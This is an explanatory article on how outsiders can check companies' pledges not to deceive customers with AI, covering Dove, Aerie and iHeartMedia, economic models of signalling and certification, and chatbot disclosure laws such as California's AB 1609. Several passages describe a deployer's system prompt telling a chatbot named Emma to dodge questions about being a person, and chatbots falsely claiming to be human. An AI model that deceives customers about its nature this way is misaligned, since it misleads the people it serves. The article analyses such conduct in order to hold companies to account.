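# How outsiders can check a company's promise not to deceive customers with AI

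## What companies promise about AI and deception

A non-deception pledge is a business's public promise not to use AI to mislead its customers. The beauty brand Dove made one in April 2024, and clothing, radio and marketing companies have since made their own. These pledges fall into three types, based on what a customer might mistake for real. An AI persona is a name, voice, face or life story that a business gives an AI system so that it seems to be a particular person, such as a radio host who does not exist. A synthetic review is AI-written text that a business presents as the experience of a customer who never had it. Fake imagery is an AI-made picture or film that a business presents as a record of a real person, product or place.

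The families overlap, and an AI-made woman who praises a shampoo on video belongs to all three. Guidance from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business body that issues advertising codes, covers this case. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, it warns marketers not to let an AI-generated human pass for a real user of a product, or for a doctor or dentist endorsing it, without appropriate disclosure. Disclosure here means telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-made content.

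### Imagery: Dove and Aerie

Dove's pledge renewed a "Real Beauty" campaign that the brand, which belongs to Unilever, had run since 2004. On 8 April 2024 Dove (2024) promised to "never use AI imagery in place of real women" and to keep its content "free of digital and AI distortion". Other statements from the same campaign put the promise differently:

- In a press release the next day, Dove (2024) spoke of "never using AI in place of real people in its advertising". The same release quotes the brand's marketing chief, Alessandro Manfredi, on a pledge "to never use AI in our communications".
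- The web page Dove's *Beauty in the AI age* has a commitment to "never using AI to create or distort women's images".
- The parent company's article, Unilever's *20 years on*, has "never use AI-generated content to represent real women in its advertisements".

These promises rule out different things. Putting an AI-drawn bathroom behind a real woman breaks only Manfredi's version. Using AI to smooth a real woman's skin breaks the website's version and the line about distortion, but arguably not Unilever's. Someone who found either picture would have to decide which sentence was the promise before saying whether Dove had broken it.

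This already matters for *The Code*, the film that launched the pledge. According to Retail Dive, Dove said that all the AI images in the film came from real generative AI tools. Some of them show women. PetaPixel's *Dove Says It'll Never Use AI on Women in Its Advertisements* describes one of a woman in a wheelchair, which the film presents as an example of what an AI tool produces when the user's request mentions Dove. So Dove used AI to create images of women in the advertisement that announced it would never do so. Few viewers can have been misled, since the film presents the images as AI output, and Dove can fairly say that it did not use them "in place of real women". Under the website's wording, the only defence is that the promise applied from the next advertisement on.

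The pledge also leaves many uses of AI unrestricted. Unilever describes an in-house system, the Beauty AI Studio, that produces marketing assets for Dove and its sister brands up to 30% faster, but doesn't specify whether any of those assets show people. Dove can use AI to make pictures of bottles and foam without breaking its promise about images of women. Dove's website also has an AI "Scalp & Hair Therapist", which IMD, a business school, lists among Unilever's tools for diagnosis and product recommendation. The promise doesn't cover how that tool presents itself to customers. *Dove's latest real beauty drive*, an academic's commentary in The Conversation, concluded that Dove was not anti-AI and pointed to the guide Dove had published on prompting image generators for more "inclusive" results.

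Dove's *Real beauty pledge* (2025) repeats the brand's promise that the women it features will approve all images of them. This is a real control over retouching, because a woman can recognise when her own face has been altered. It doesn't cover a wholly AI-generated woman, because there is no real person to withhold approval. If Dove broke the pledge by using such an image, its marketing staff and advertising agencies would be the ones to know.

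Aerie, the underwear and loungewear brand of American Eagle Outfitters, stopped retouching its models in 2014. Kiefer reports in *Aerie Rejects AI in Ads, Vowing to Stay ‘100% Real’* that in October 2025 the brand added a promise never to create images of people or bodies with AI for its campaigns, and said it would require the same of its partners and the social-media creators it works with. A film with the actor Pamela Anderson took the pledge to a wider audience in March 2026. Ryan, in *Aerie Recruits Pamela Anderson To Highlight No-AI Models Promise*, quotes the wording by then as "no AI-generated bodies, no AI-generated people. Ever."

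Aerie's promise is tighter than anything in Dove's campaign, but it covers only people, and Aerie sells clothes. A shopper might care more whether the bra in the picture is real than whether the model is. Aerie's marketing chief, Stacey McCormick, included products in an interview for Marketing Brew's *Aerie doubles down on its no-AI pledge in its latest campaign*, where she described the acceptable uses of AI as planning and other work that does not create or alter "humans or people or products". The slogan does not mention products. Aerie still uses AI behind the scenes. According to Zwieglinska's *Pamela Anderson fronts Aerie’s anti-AI push as it bans generated bodies*, the company's guidelines permit it in media buying, analytics and performance marketing (advertising that a company buys and adjusts by measured results).

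Aerie's staff would be well placed to notice a breach in the main campaigns, because the company shoots and processes those pictures itself. A breach by creators would be harder to notice, because they work on their own phones, with apps that increasingly have AI editing built in. McCormick conceded this difficulty to O'Brien (2026) in *Aerie Takes a Stand Against AI Marketing With Pamela Anderson*, asking how much control a brand can have "if you're not able to know who's actually doing the work".

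L'Oréal's *Responsible advertising & marketing communications policy* bars lifelike AI-made faces, bodies, hair and skin when they serve "to support/enhance product benefits". The policy may well allow an AI-made face in a mood film that makes no claim for a cream. The Chinese business site Huxiu left out that condition in its 2026 article *从欧莱雅到联合利华* ("From L'Oréal to Unilever"), which reported a ban on realistic AI faces, skin and bodies in all external communication. Customers who learn of a pledge from the press may therefore think the company promised more than it did.

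### Personas: iHeartMedia

The same thing happened to iHeartMedia, a large American radio group, whose stations began calling themselves "Guaranteed Human" in their hourly identification on 24 November 2025. Radio Ink's *iHeartMedia Draws Industry Line Against AI Voices With New Policy* reported that the policy prohibited synthetic music. The staff memo behind the policy, which *iHeart Launches Anti-AI “Guaranteed Human” Campaign* (Venta, 2025) printed in full, is narrower. In it, the programming executive Tom Poleman wrote that iHeart does not use "AI-generated personalities", that its podcasts are also "Guaranteed Human", and that it does not play AI music featuring "synthetic vocalists pretending to be human".

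The scope of the music promise depends on those last words. The promise doesn't cover an AI-made instrumental, which has no vocalist, or a singer whom the record company openly bills as artificial, since nobody is pretending. It does cover a case like The Velvet Sundown, a generative AI project that posed as a human band and gathered millions of streams within weeks, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). iHeart's creative chief, Rahul Sabnis, has since given a different test, that music on the stations will always have a human behind it. This test could exclude the instrumental but allow The Velvet Sundown, because some human presumably started the project.

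The memo is clearer about hosts, though it encourages staff to use AI for "show prep" and editing. Poleman did not say whether a human host may read lines that AI drafted.

If iHeart broke its promise about hosts, people inside the station would know. With music, iHeart itself could be deceived, since it plays recordings that other people made. ARIA (2026), the Australian industry association, announced that in July 2026 the record industry introduced two labels for individual tracks, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". These labels may help outsiders somewhat. A listener who heard a song labeled "AI-Generated" on an iHeart station would have a reason to investigate, but a supplier who wanted to pass off a synthetic singer as human would have a strong reason to omit the label.

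### Reviews, and policies without a contract

Companies tend to put promises about reviews in their general AI policies. Ironmark (2025), a marketing company, touches on all three families in a single line of its one-page policy, where it states that it does not use AI to "generate fake reviews, impersonate individuals, or create misleading content". The promise about reviews is clear but narrow. It does not mention fake reviews written by a person, and it binds Ironmark but not its clients, so a client could buy fake reviews elsewhere without breaking the promise. The policy also requires human approval for any AI-assisted content before publication, so at least one employee ought to know of a breach. It gives an email address for questions but no consequence for breaking the rule.

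Pulse Insights, which runs surveys on other companies' websites, says openly that its policy is for information and "does not create contractual obligations". The policy assures visitors who answer a Pulse survey that they are not interacting with an AI system. A separate ban on using the service to generate deceptive content also appears in the terms of service, which are binding. The assurance that matters most to visitors is therefore in the document with the least contractual force, though a false public statement may still have consequences under consumer law.

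Dove, Aerie and iHeart have described their pledges at length in press releases, a staff memo and interviews, but they don't mention an outside auditor, a public archive of original files, or a penalty for a breach in any of them. They may have private checks, but customers can't learn anything from checks that are kept private. L'Oréal goes a little further by letting people outside the company raise concerns through a website, though these go to its own ethics department.

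### Developer, deployer, customer

Few of the businesses that make these promises built the AI they use. The company that builds a model is the developer, and a business that uses the model with customers is the deployer. The deployer normally makes the promise. L'Oréal, for example, makes images on a platform it designed, which runs models from Google, Adobe, NVIDIA and others. More companies can be involved. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to Pulse Insights, which uses them to help draft surveys. A client then approves a survey and puts it on its website, and the person who fills it in may never have heard of Pulse.

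A deployer adapts a developer's chatbot model largely through standing written instructions, called the system prompt. The deployer's software sends these to the model ahead of whatever the customer types, and the model bases its reply on both. The deployer can use the system prompt to set the tone and the permitted topics. It can also tell the model that its name is Emma, that it works on the support team, and that it should change the subject when someone asks whether Emma is a person. The customer normally sees only the replies, not the system prompt.

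Two shops can rent the same model but give it different instructions, so their chatbots may treat customers quite differently. The developer's tests of the model therefore cannot establish how either shop's chatbot behaves. A test of a shop's own chatbot applies only to the instructions it had that day, and the shop can rewrite those overnight without any visible sign on its website.

### Why "never" is hard to confirm

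"We photographed this woman in our studio" is a claim about one event, and enough evidence from the camera files, the contract and the woman herself can settle it. "We never use AI-generated people" covers every picture the company has published or will publish. A single counterexample would disprove it, but no number of clean pictures can prove it, because the next one may be the exception.

A random sample with no breaches is some evidence that a company rarely breaks its pledge. If a share *p* of a brand's pictures break the pledge, the chance that *n* pictures drawn at random include no breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 pictures and one breach in every hundred, that chance is about 5%, so 300 clean pictures are decent evidence that breaches are less common than that. With one breach in a thousand, the chance is 74%, so a sample of 300 would usually contain no breach. The calculation also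 assumes that the researcher can sample all of the brand's pictures, including advertisements that only some customers see, and can recognise an AI-made person on sight, since convincing fakes would be counted as clean.

A company could instead document each picture as it is made. This would replace the claim of "never" with a separate claim about each picture, but someone would still have to confirm that the records include every picture.

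### Five questions to ask of a pledge

These difficulties come down to five questions, which apply to chatbots and reviews as much as to pictures.

1. Is the promise precise? Two strangers with the same facts should agree on whether the company broke it. Sabnis, in Radio Ink's *iHeart CCO Crunches the Numbers Behind ‘Guaranteed Human’*, described iHeart's pledge as a declared value rather than a technical rule and did not claim that the company had mapped every edge case. Strangers will disagree about the edge cases.

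2. Does evidence exist? A photo shoot leaves camera files and invoices behind it. A chatbot conversation leaves a record only if somebody saves one, and an old system prompt may survive nowhere.

3. Can an outsider reach it? Pulse Insights collects evidence on its internal controls at least quarterly, and shows their current status to clients and prospective clients who sign a confidentiality agreement. A journalist gets nothing. In music the obstacle is the product itself: anyone can read a piece of software's licence, as the music-technology founder Cynthia Zhu observes in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), but nobody can confirm by inspection that a human sang a song.

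4. Can the company choose what is seen? Aerie planned to release behind-the-scenes footage of Anderson on set. Such footage is good evidence about that shoot and poor evidence about the rest of Aerie's pictures, because Aerie picked the shoot.

5. Does a breach cost anything? Poleman told iHeart's staff that "Guaranteed Human" was a promise and no mere tagline, and the company has applied to register the phrase as a trademark, so exposure would at least damage something it evidently values. That cost arises only if somebody finds out.

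## When a promise tells a customer anything

Someone who buys a bra from Aerie can judge its fit and stitching at home, but can't tell from wearing it whether the woman in the advertisement was real. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards.

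*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists now use the term "credence good" in two ways. In the first, the buyer doesn't know what they need but can tell whether it worked. A car owner, for example, can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed all those new parts. In the second, the buyer knows what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna. A pledge not to deceive customers is a credence good in the second sense.

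Competition does not reliably drive fraud out of such markets. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the 1973 paper argued that competing sellers would persistently prescribe more service than their customers needed. Their own model has two repair shops that charge the same hourly price, and customers who can get a second opinion at a cost. The model has no fraud-free equilibrium, meaning a situation without fraud in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Chiu and Karni warn that this is not a general model of credence goods, and needless repairs differ from fake reviews. But in both cases the seller knows something that the buyer cannot easily find out.

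Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies on 936 people who played buyers and sellers in sixteen versions of a market. Liability, a rule that sellers must supply good enough quality, made a crucial difference to how efficiently the market worked. Verifiability, which let buyers see what they had received, had a minor effect at best, and letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds did little.

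This result counts less against checking than it seems to, because the buyers in the experiment did not know what they needed. They could see what they had received but not whether it was right for them. Someone who wants a real photograph already knows what they need, so they only have to check that the photograph is real. The experimenters also imposed liability by removing the sellers' option to supply too little. A regulator can't do that to a retailer, and has to find a breach before it can act on it.

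### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. When every sender wants the same response, cheap talk conveys nothing. If customers bought more from firms that pledged not to deceive them, a deceptive firm could make the same pledge for free and gain the same extra sales. Every firm would then make the pledge, and customers would have no reason to respond to it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, lists this among the cases in which no equilibrium is informative.

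Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a milder conflict, where the two sides' interests partly agree. The sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and messages can be more informative when the interests are closer. If a cream's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the customer may want to estimate it accurately while the brand wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. By the equation in Wolitzky's notes, the brand can then credibly convey only whether the quality is below 0.3 ("ordinary") or above it ("good"). A customer who hears "ordinary" estimates 0.15, and one who hears "good" estimates 0.65. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the brand would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching words. If the brand wants an estimate 0.25 or more too high, it can't credibly convey even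 this distinction.

A statement with nothing to back it up can still be useful when the speaker has no stake in the answer. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a shop sells two products, the customer will buy at most one, and the shop doesn't mind which. The shop can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises its chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A pledge is different because the company has a strong interest in customers believing it.

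### Costly signals

Customers can use a message to tell honest firms from deceivers if it costs the deceivers more to send. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this works for job applicants whose ability employers cannot see. In the paper's example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 1/2. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The weaker workers get no education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and the stronger workers get *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, although education makes nobody in the example more productive.

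A press release fails Spence's condition because it costs an honest firm and a deceiver the same. An expensive film on its own fails for the same reason, since Pamela Anderson's fee would not have been higher if Aerie's other models had been synthetic. Letting an outsider pick any picture and inspect its camera files comes closer to meeting the condition, because it takes an honest brand some staff time, while a deceiver must also forge the files or risk exposure.

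Going by Spence's numbers, honest firms may also have a reason not to volunteer for this. If the stronger workers stand for honest firms and make up 70% of the market, then when nobody signals, customers pay every firm the average value, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. With signalling, an honest firm receives 2 but spends more than 0.5 on proof, leaving it less than 1.5. Honest firms as a group would do better if nobody proved anything, as long as customers kept paying for the average. Raising the threshold leaves honest firms even worse off without separating them from deceivers any better, so a check should be no more burdensome than is needed to deter deceivers.

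### What a check adds

Suppose that 70% of firms are honest and that every firm makes the pledge. A customer who reads a firm's pledge still has a 70% chance of dealing with an honest firm. Now suppose someone checks all the firms with a method that catches 40% of deceivers and never accuses an honest firm. Out of 100 firms, all 70 honest ones and 18 of the 30 deceivers pass, so 70/88, or about 80%, of the firms that pass are honest. If the method catches 90% of deceivers, only three deceivers pass, and the honest share rises to 70/73, or about 96%.

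In general, if *h* is the share of honest firms and *d* is the share of deceivers that the check catches, then

P(honest | pass) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)).

Without a check, *d* = 0 and the formula returns *h*. The pledge alone would carry information only if some deceivers refused to make it. If half of them refused to lie outright, 85 firms would pledge and 70 of those, or 82%, would be honest, which is slightly better than the result with the 40% check.

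Real checks also flag some honest firms. If the 40% check wrongly flags one honest firm in ten, a customer's confidence that a firm that passes is honest falls only to 78%. But seven of the 19 firms it flags are honest, so a journalist who published all 19 names would be wrong about more than a third of them.

Repeating a weak check helps only if it misses deceivers by chance. Two independent rounds that each catch 40% of deceivers would raise belief in the promise to about 87%. But if the 18 deceivers who passed the first round use an image generator that the method can't recognise, they will pass the second round too, and belief will stay at 80%.

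### What certifiers choose to reveal

Few customers will run such a check themselves, and a certifier who runs it for them decides how much of the result to publish. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, for a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and can still keep a large share of the value that trade creates. One explanation is that customers assume the worst of a product with no seal, so firms will pay a lot to get a seal. Detailed grades would give the weaker firms less reason to buy it. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

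The result is weaker when firms can choose how good to be, as they can with a pledge. According to *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), a certifier then has to reveal something, because otherwise firms have no incentive to improve. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier raises quality in such a market, but not as much as if buyers could see everything.

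Certifiers often publish very little. *Coarse Grades*, a study of certification, cites Underwriters Laboratory, which bases its pass/fail labels on test results that it typically keeps confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label likewise shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. A pass/fail "no fake reviews" seal could cover both a shop with no fake reviews and one that only just met the standard.

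### When deceiving pays

Checks can also change what firms do in the first place. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated crime as something that governments influence through the chance of catching offenders and the punishment for those they convict. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, deceiving pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is everything the firm loses if that happens, including fines, refunds and departing customers. A reference article on FindLaw sets out a more general version that allows for attitudes to risk, and adds that some models let a convicted offender keep part of the gain. In that case *L* is smaller than it looks.

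Suppose, with invented numbers, that fake reviews would earn a shop $200,000 and the maximum fine is $5 million. Outsiders notice one scheme in five, and the regulator takes up a quarter of those and proves a fifth of the cases it takes up. The chance of a penalty is then 1%, so the expected fine is $50,000 even if every penalized shop pays the maximum. Deceiving customers leaves the shop $150,000 ahead on average. Doubling the maximum fine would still leave it $100,000 ahead. Raising the chance of a penalty to 5% at the old maximum would make the expected fine $250,000, and the shop would lose $50,000 on average.

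A shop may also stand to lose less than the maximum penalty. If courts usually impose $500,000, the chance of a penalty has to exceed 40% to deter the shop. A shop with only $300,000 can't lose more than that, whatever the statute allows, so the chance would have to exceed two in three to deter its owner.

### Verifiable claims

The economic models assume that a check exists. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how to make one possible for AI developers' claims. They define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than mathematical proof and looser than the usual standard in economics. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, economic models of verifiable disclosure let people withhold information but not lie. If honest firms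 could easily prove their honesty in that strict sense, customers would grow suspicious of any firm that stayed silent.

Brundage and colleagues divide the means of verification into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and make their conduct more visible. Examples are outside audits, exercises in which a team tries to make a system misbehave, rewards for reporting flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
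- Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system. They include audit trails, which record how a system was built and used, and methods for interpreting what a model does.
- Hardware mechanisms concern the physical computers, and include chips with security features and precise measurement of the computing power that a project used.

The report focuses on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and on the companies that build AI, so its methods need some adapting to check a shop's honesty. An audit trail could preserve each version of a chatbot's system prompt and the dates it was in use, but an auditor would still have to confirm that these were the prompts used with customers. Secure hardware could sign a statement of which program was running. Measuring computing power would do little to expose a fake review.

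Brundage and colleagues give examples of developers' claims that range from following stated rules on data use to acting, broadly, in line with "society's interests". Evidence can show that a company broke a data rule, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that it had broken the promise about society's interests. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification would not be enough without governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

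### Honesty without checks, and deception around them

A company may well keep a promise that nobody checks. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied markets where no court or other third party enforces contracts and customers can punish a seller only by leaving. Sellers can still keep their word if they charge a premium, because cheating then puts a stream of profitable sales at risk. In the invented example above, a well-known brand might lose $20 million in future profit on top of the $5 million fine. At the same 1% risk, its expected loss is $250,000, which is more than the $200,000 gain, so it stays honest. An obscure shop with only the fine to lose would not.

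The need for repeat custom can keep a seller honest only if customers eventually find out when they have been deceived. Klein and Leffler's example of a quality that is hard to measure is the taste of a hamburger, which any customer can judge at the first bite. Customers have no such direct way to tell that a review is fake. In experiments described by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, sellers did not build a reputation for good quality just because they needed repeat custom, but they did when their advertising or labelling had to be truthful.

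Staff can also make a company keep its promise, by refusing to take part in a deception or by telling someone about it. Suppose 20 people know about a deception and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, far above the regulator's 1%. A faked photo shoot might once have needed that many people, but one employee with an image generator can now do the work alone, which reduces the chance to 1%. AI may therefore weaken this safeguard in the companies whose promises depend on it most.

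Deceivers adapt to checks, sometimes by being vague. Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, modelled a seller who advises buyers and may pay a fine for misleading them. When the authority needs stronger proof to impose the fine, the seller's advice becomes more biased and less precise. If a regulator insists on near-certainty, companies may therefore make promises too vague to break.

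Deceivers can also move their deception to places the check doesn't cover. Santa Clara University's *How Trust Is Abused in Free Markets* describes how merchants introduced weights and measures as a sign of legitimacy, and how dishonest sellers then adopted the same scales and put a thumb on them. A modern equivalent would be a brand that keeps synthetic models off the website its auditor checks but leaves their use to the social-media creators it pays. Suppose 20 of the 30 deceivers in the earlier example do this, and the 90% check covers only websites. It catches nine of the ten who still deceive on their websites, so 21 deceivers pass along with the 70 honest firms. Customers who know the advertised catch rate will be 96% confident that a firm that passed is honest, when the right figure is 77%.

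## Laws that require a chatbot to say it is one

A company that breaks its own pledge may face no penalty. Several American states and the European Union now have disclosure laws for chatbots, which apply whether or not the company promised anything. The laws differ mostly in what triggers the duty to disclose. One law depends on what the company intended, others depend on how the chatbot would seem to a reasonable person or on whether the customer asked, and a few apply to every conversation.

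What triggers a law's disclosure requirement largely determines whether an outsider can show a breach with a black-box test, which uses only what a customer could send and receive.

### Intent: California's 2019 law

California's first bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a person breaks it by using a bot to communicate online with someone in California, if all of the following are true:

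- The person intends to mislead the other about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot escapes liability.

Suppose a shop's chatbot claims to be a person but describes a coat's price and fabric correctly. A customer who saves the chat can show that the chatbot falsely claimed to be a person, but not what the shop intended. Since what the chatbot said about the coat was true, the shop can also argue that it deceived nobody about the content of the chat. A line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to claim to be human would be strong evidence of intent. A customer normally can't obtain that line, though a prosecutor might.

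The definitions leave other gaps. An account counts as a bot only if a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of its actions, so a shop whose staff write some of Emma's replies could dispute that the law applies. The law also covers only online communication, not ordinary phone calls. It has no penalty clause, so prosecutors have to rely on California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Customers who lost money can also sue under that law.

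### Questions and appearances: Utah, Maine and the EU

In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it when the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. Anyone can test this by typing the question, and if the chatbot lies, the transcript provides most of the evidence of a violation. In regulated occupations, such as medicine, the provider must disclose high-risk uses of AI at the start, for example when the system collects health data or gives personal advice. A business outside these occupations doesn't have to disclose its use of AI if nobody asks. Since 2025 Utah has also protected businesses whose chatbots identify themselves as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

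Maine's law, passed in 2025, bars a business from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. The law applies whether or not the consumer asks, and whatever the business intends. Any dispute is therefore about the overall impression. A chat window might show the name Emma and a photograph, which suggest a person, but also a small robot icon in the corner. A researcher could show the window to 200 people and ask who or what they thought was replying. If 60 answered "a person", the two sides could still argue about whether 30% was enough, because the statute sets no percentage.

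Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, people who interact directly with an AI system must be told that it is one by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An outsider only has to show that no notice appeared, and the company then has to argue that the chatbot was obviously an AI. That argument is stronger if the chatbot has a name like ShopBot, but weak if it has a human name and photograph.

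The duty falls on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that builds its own chatbot on a rented model may therefore be a provider as well as a deployer. A shop that buys a finished chatbot from a software company usually isn't a provider, so a customer who finds no notice may also have to work out which company should have supplied one.

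The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, including the marking of AI-made content by systems already on the market, but it did not propose changing the date for chatbots. The chatbot duty has applied since August. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

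### Companion chatbots

Most of the newest American laws concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. The New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to AI. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve business purposes, so the laws would rarely cover a chatbot that handles a shop's returns. They might cover an AI persona that a brand offered its fans as a daily confidant.

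New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another every three hours if the conversation continues. A tester can check this by timing the notices. California's SB 243 requires notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. It defines companions broadly, covering systems capable of "meeting a user's social needs", but Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes an exception for chatbots used only for customer service.

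SB 243 is unusual in letting users sue. People harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). A researcher who only records a missing notice has not been harmed and would have to pass the evidence to someone who has. California has since added to these rules with SB 1119, a children's safety law that Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* lists as signed.

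According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington's law goes furthest on identity because it requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states apply this rule only when the user is a minor. From 2027, one recorded claim to be human could be enough to show a breach in Washington.

### AB 1609 and customer service

California has passed a similar ban for customer service. The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, four weeks after the Assembly gave its final approval by 58 votes to 18. The signed text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), sets no starting date. California bills without an urgency clause normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the Senate committee recorded no such clause for this one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) also gives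 the date as 1 January 2027.

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. Such a business "shall not represent that a customer service chatbot is a human", with no exception for good intentions or for customers who weren't fooled. It must also disclose clearly and conspicuously that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The version the Senate committee analysed in June had "would be misled", so the final wording probably makes the disclosure duty slightly easier to trigger.

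The business has to give the notice in the medium the chatbot uses. A phone chatbot needs a spoken notice, and a sentence on the company's website is not enough. An outsider can check this by calling the number and, where the law allows, recording the conversation.

AB 1609 also requires businesses to let customers ask for a customer service agent, which the law defines as a natural person, during regular business hours through ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

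A tester can time all this, but one slow response doesn't prove a breach. A business satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, and the evidence for that is in its staffing plans and internal procedures. This defence covers only the route to a human agent, so a business that told customers its chatbot was a person could not rely on it.

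The law also excuses a business that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control or an emergency such as a telecommunications outage. A deployer could argue that this covers a chatbot that claimed to be human without being told to. That argument would be hard to win if the deployer had never tested the chatbot by asking whether it was human, or if customers had already complained about its answer.

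The route to an agent also creates a new opportunity for deception, because a company short of staff could transfer the customer to a second chatbot with a human name. This would break the flat ban if the second chatbot claimed to be human, but the customer could catch the breach only by realising that the "agent" was also AI. According to PYMNTS, Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handoff to a person into their AI service products. Records from those systems could show who took over each conversation, though customers wouldn't ordinarily see them.

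Only a public prosecutor can bring a case under AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define how to count violations, so the deterrent depends heavily on how a court counts them. If a chatbot falsely claimed to be human in 1,000 conversations and each counted separately, the maximum would be $5,000 + 999 × $10,000, or just under $10 million. If the whole deployment counted as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, which is 0.001% of revenue for the smallest business the law covers.

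Customers can't sue under AB 1609 themselves. The law leaves their rights under other laws intact, but those may not help much. In 2025, lawyers at Cooley questioned whether a missing disclosure was by itself an unfair or deceptive trade practice. A customer's main use for a transcript would be to send it to a prosecutor, who may have more urgent cases.

The law exempts consumer reporting agencies, hospital communications about care and billing, business-to-business lines, and some telephone and water services that comply with state service rules. It also excludes services that offer a free option with a chance to pay later. "Customer" means a California resident, judged by account address, so a researcher in another state would do better to work with a Californian account holder.

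AB 1609's revenue threshold leaves out obscure shops, which have less reputation to protect than a well-known brand. It adds a penalty only for the brand, even if both rent the same model. The 2019 law still covers the shop, but only if someone can prove intent.

### What each law asks an outsider to prove

The last column of the table assumes that the tester already knows the replies came from AI.

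| Law | Trigger | Timing of notice | Enforcer | Penalty | Private right to sue | Can a black-box test show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Intent to mislead, for a sale or a vote | None fixed; disclosure is a defence | Public prosecutors, through unfair competition law | Up to $2,500 per violation | Through the same law, for people who lost money | Rarely; it can't show intent |
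| Utah | A clear question from the customer; high-risk use in regulated work | When asked; at the start in regulated work | State consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation | No | Yes |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer could think the chatbot is human | None fixed | Attorney general | As for other unfair trade practices | Yes, for buyers who lost money | Partly |
| New York (companions) | Any companion conversation | At the start, then every three hours | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | No | Yes |
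| California SB 243 (companions) | A reasonable person would think the chatbot is human | None fixed for adults; every three hours for known minors | Harmed users | At least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees | Yes | Partly |
| Washington (companions, from 2027) | Any companion conversation; separate ban on claiming to be human | At the start, then every three hours | Attorney general | As under state consumer protection law | Yes | Yes |
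| California AB 1609 (from 2027) | Flat ban on claiming to be human; notice if a reasonable person is likely to be misled | None fixed; must be in the medium used | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | No | Yes for the ban, partly for the notice |
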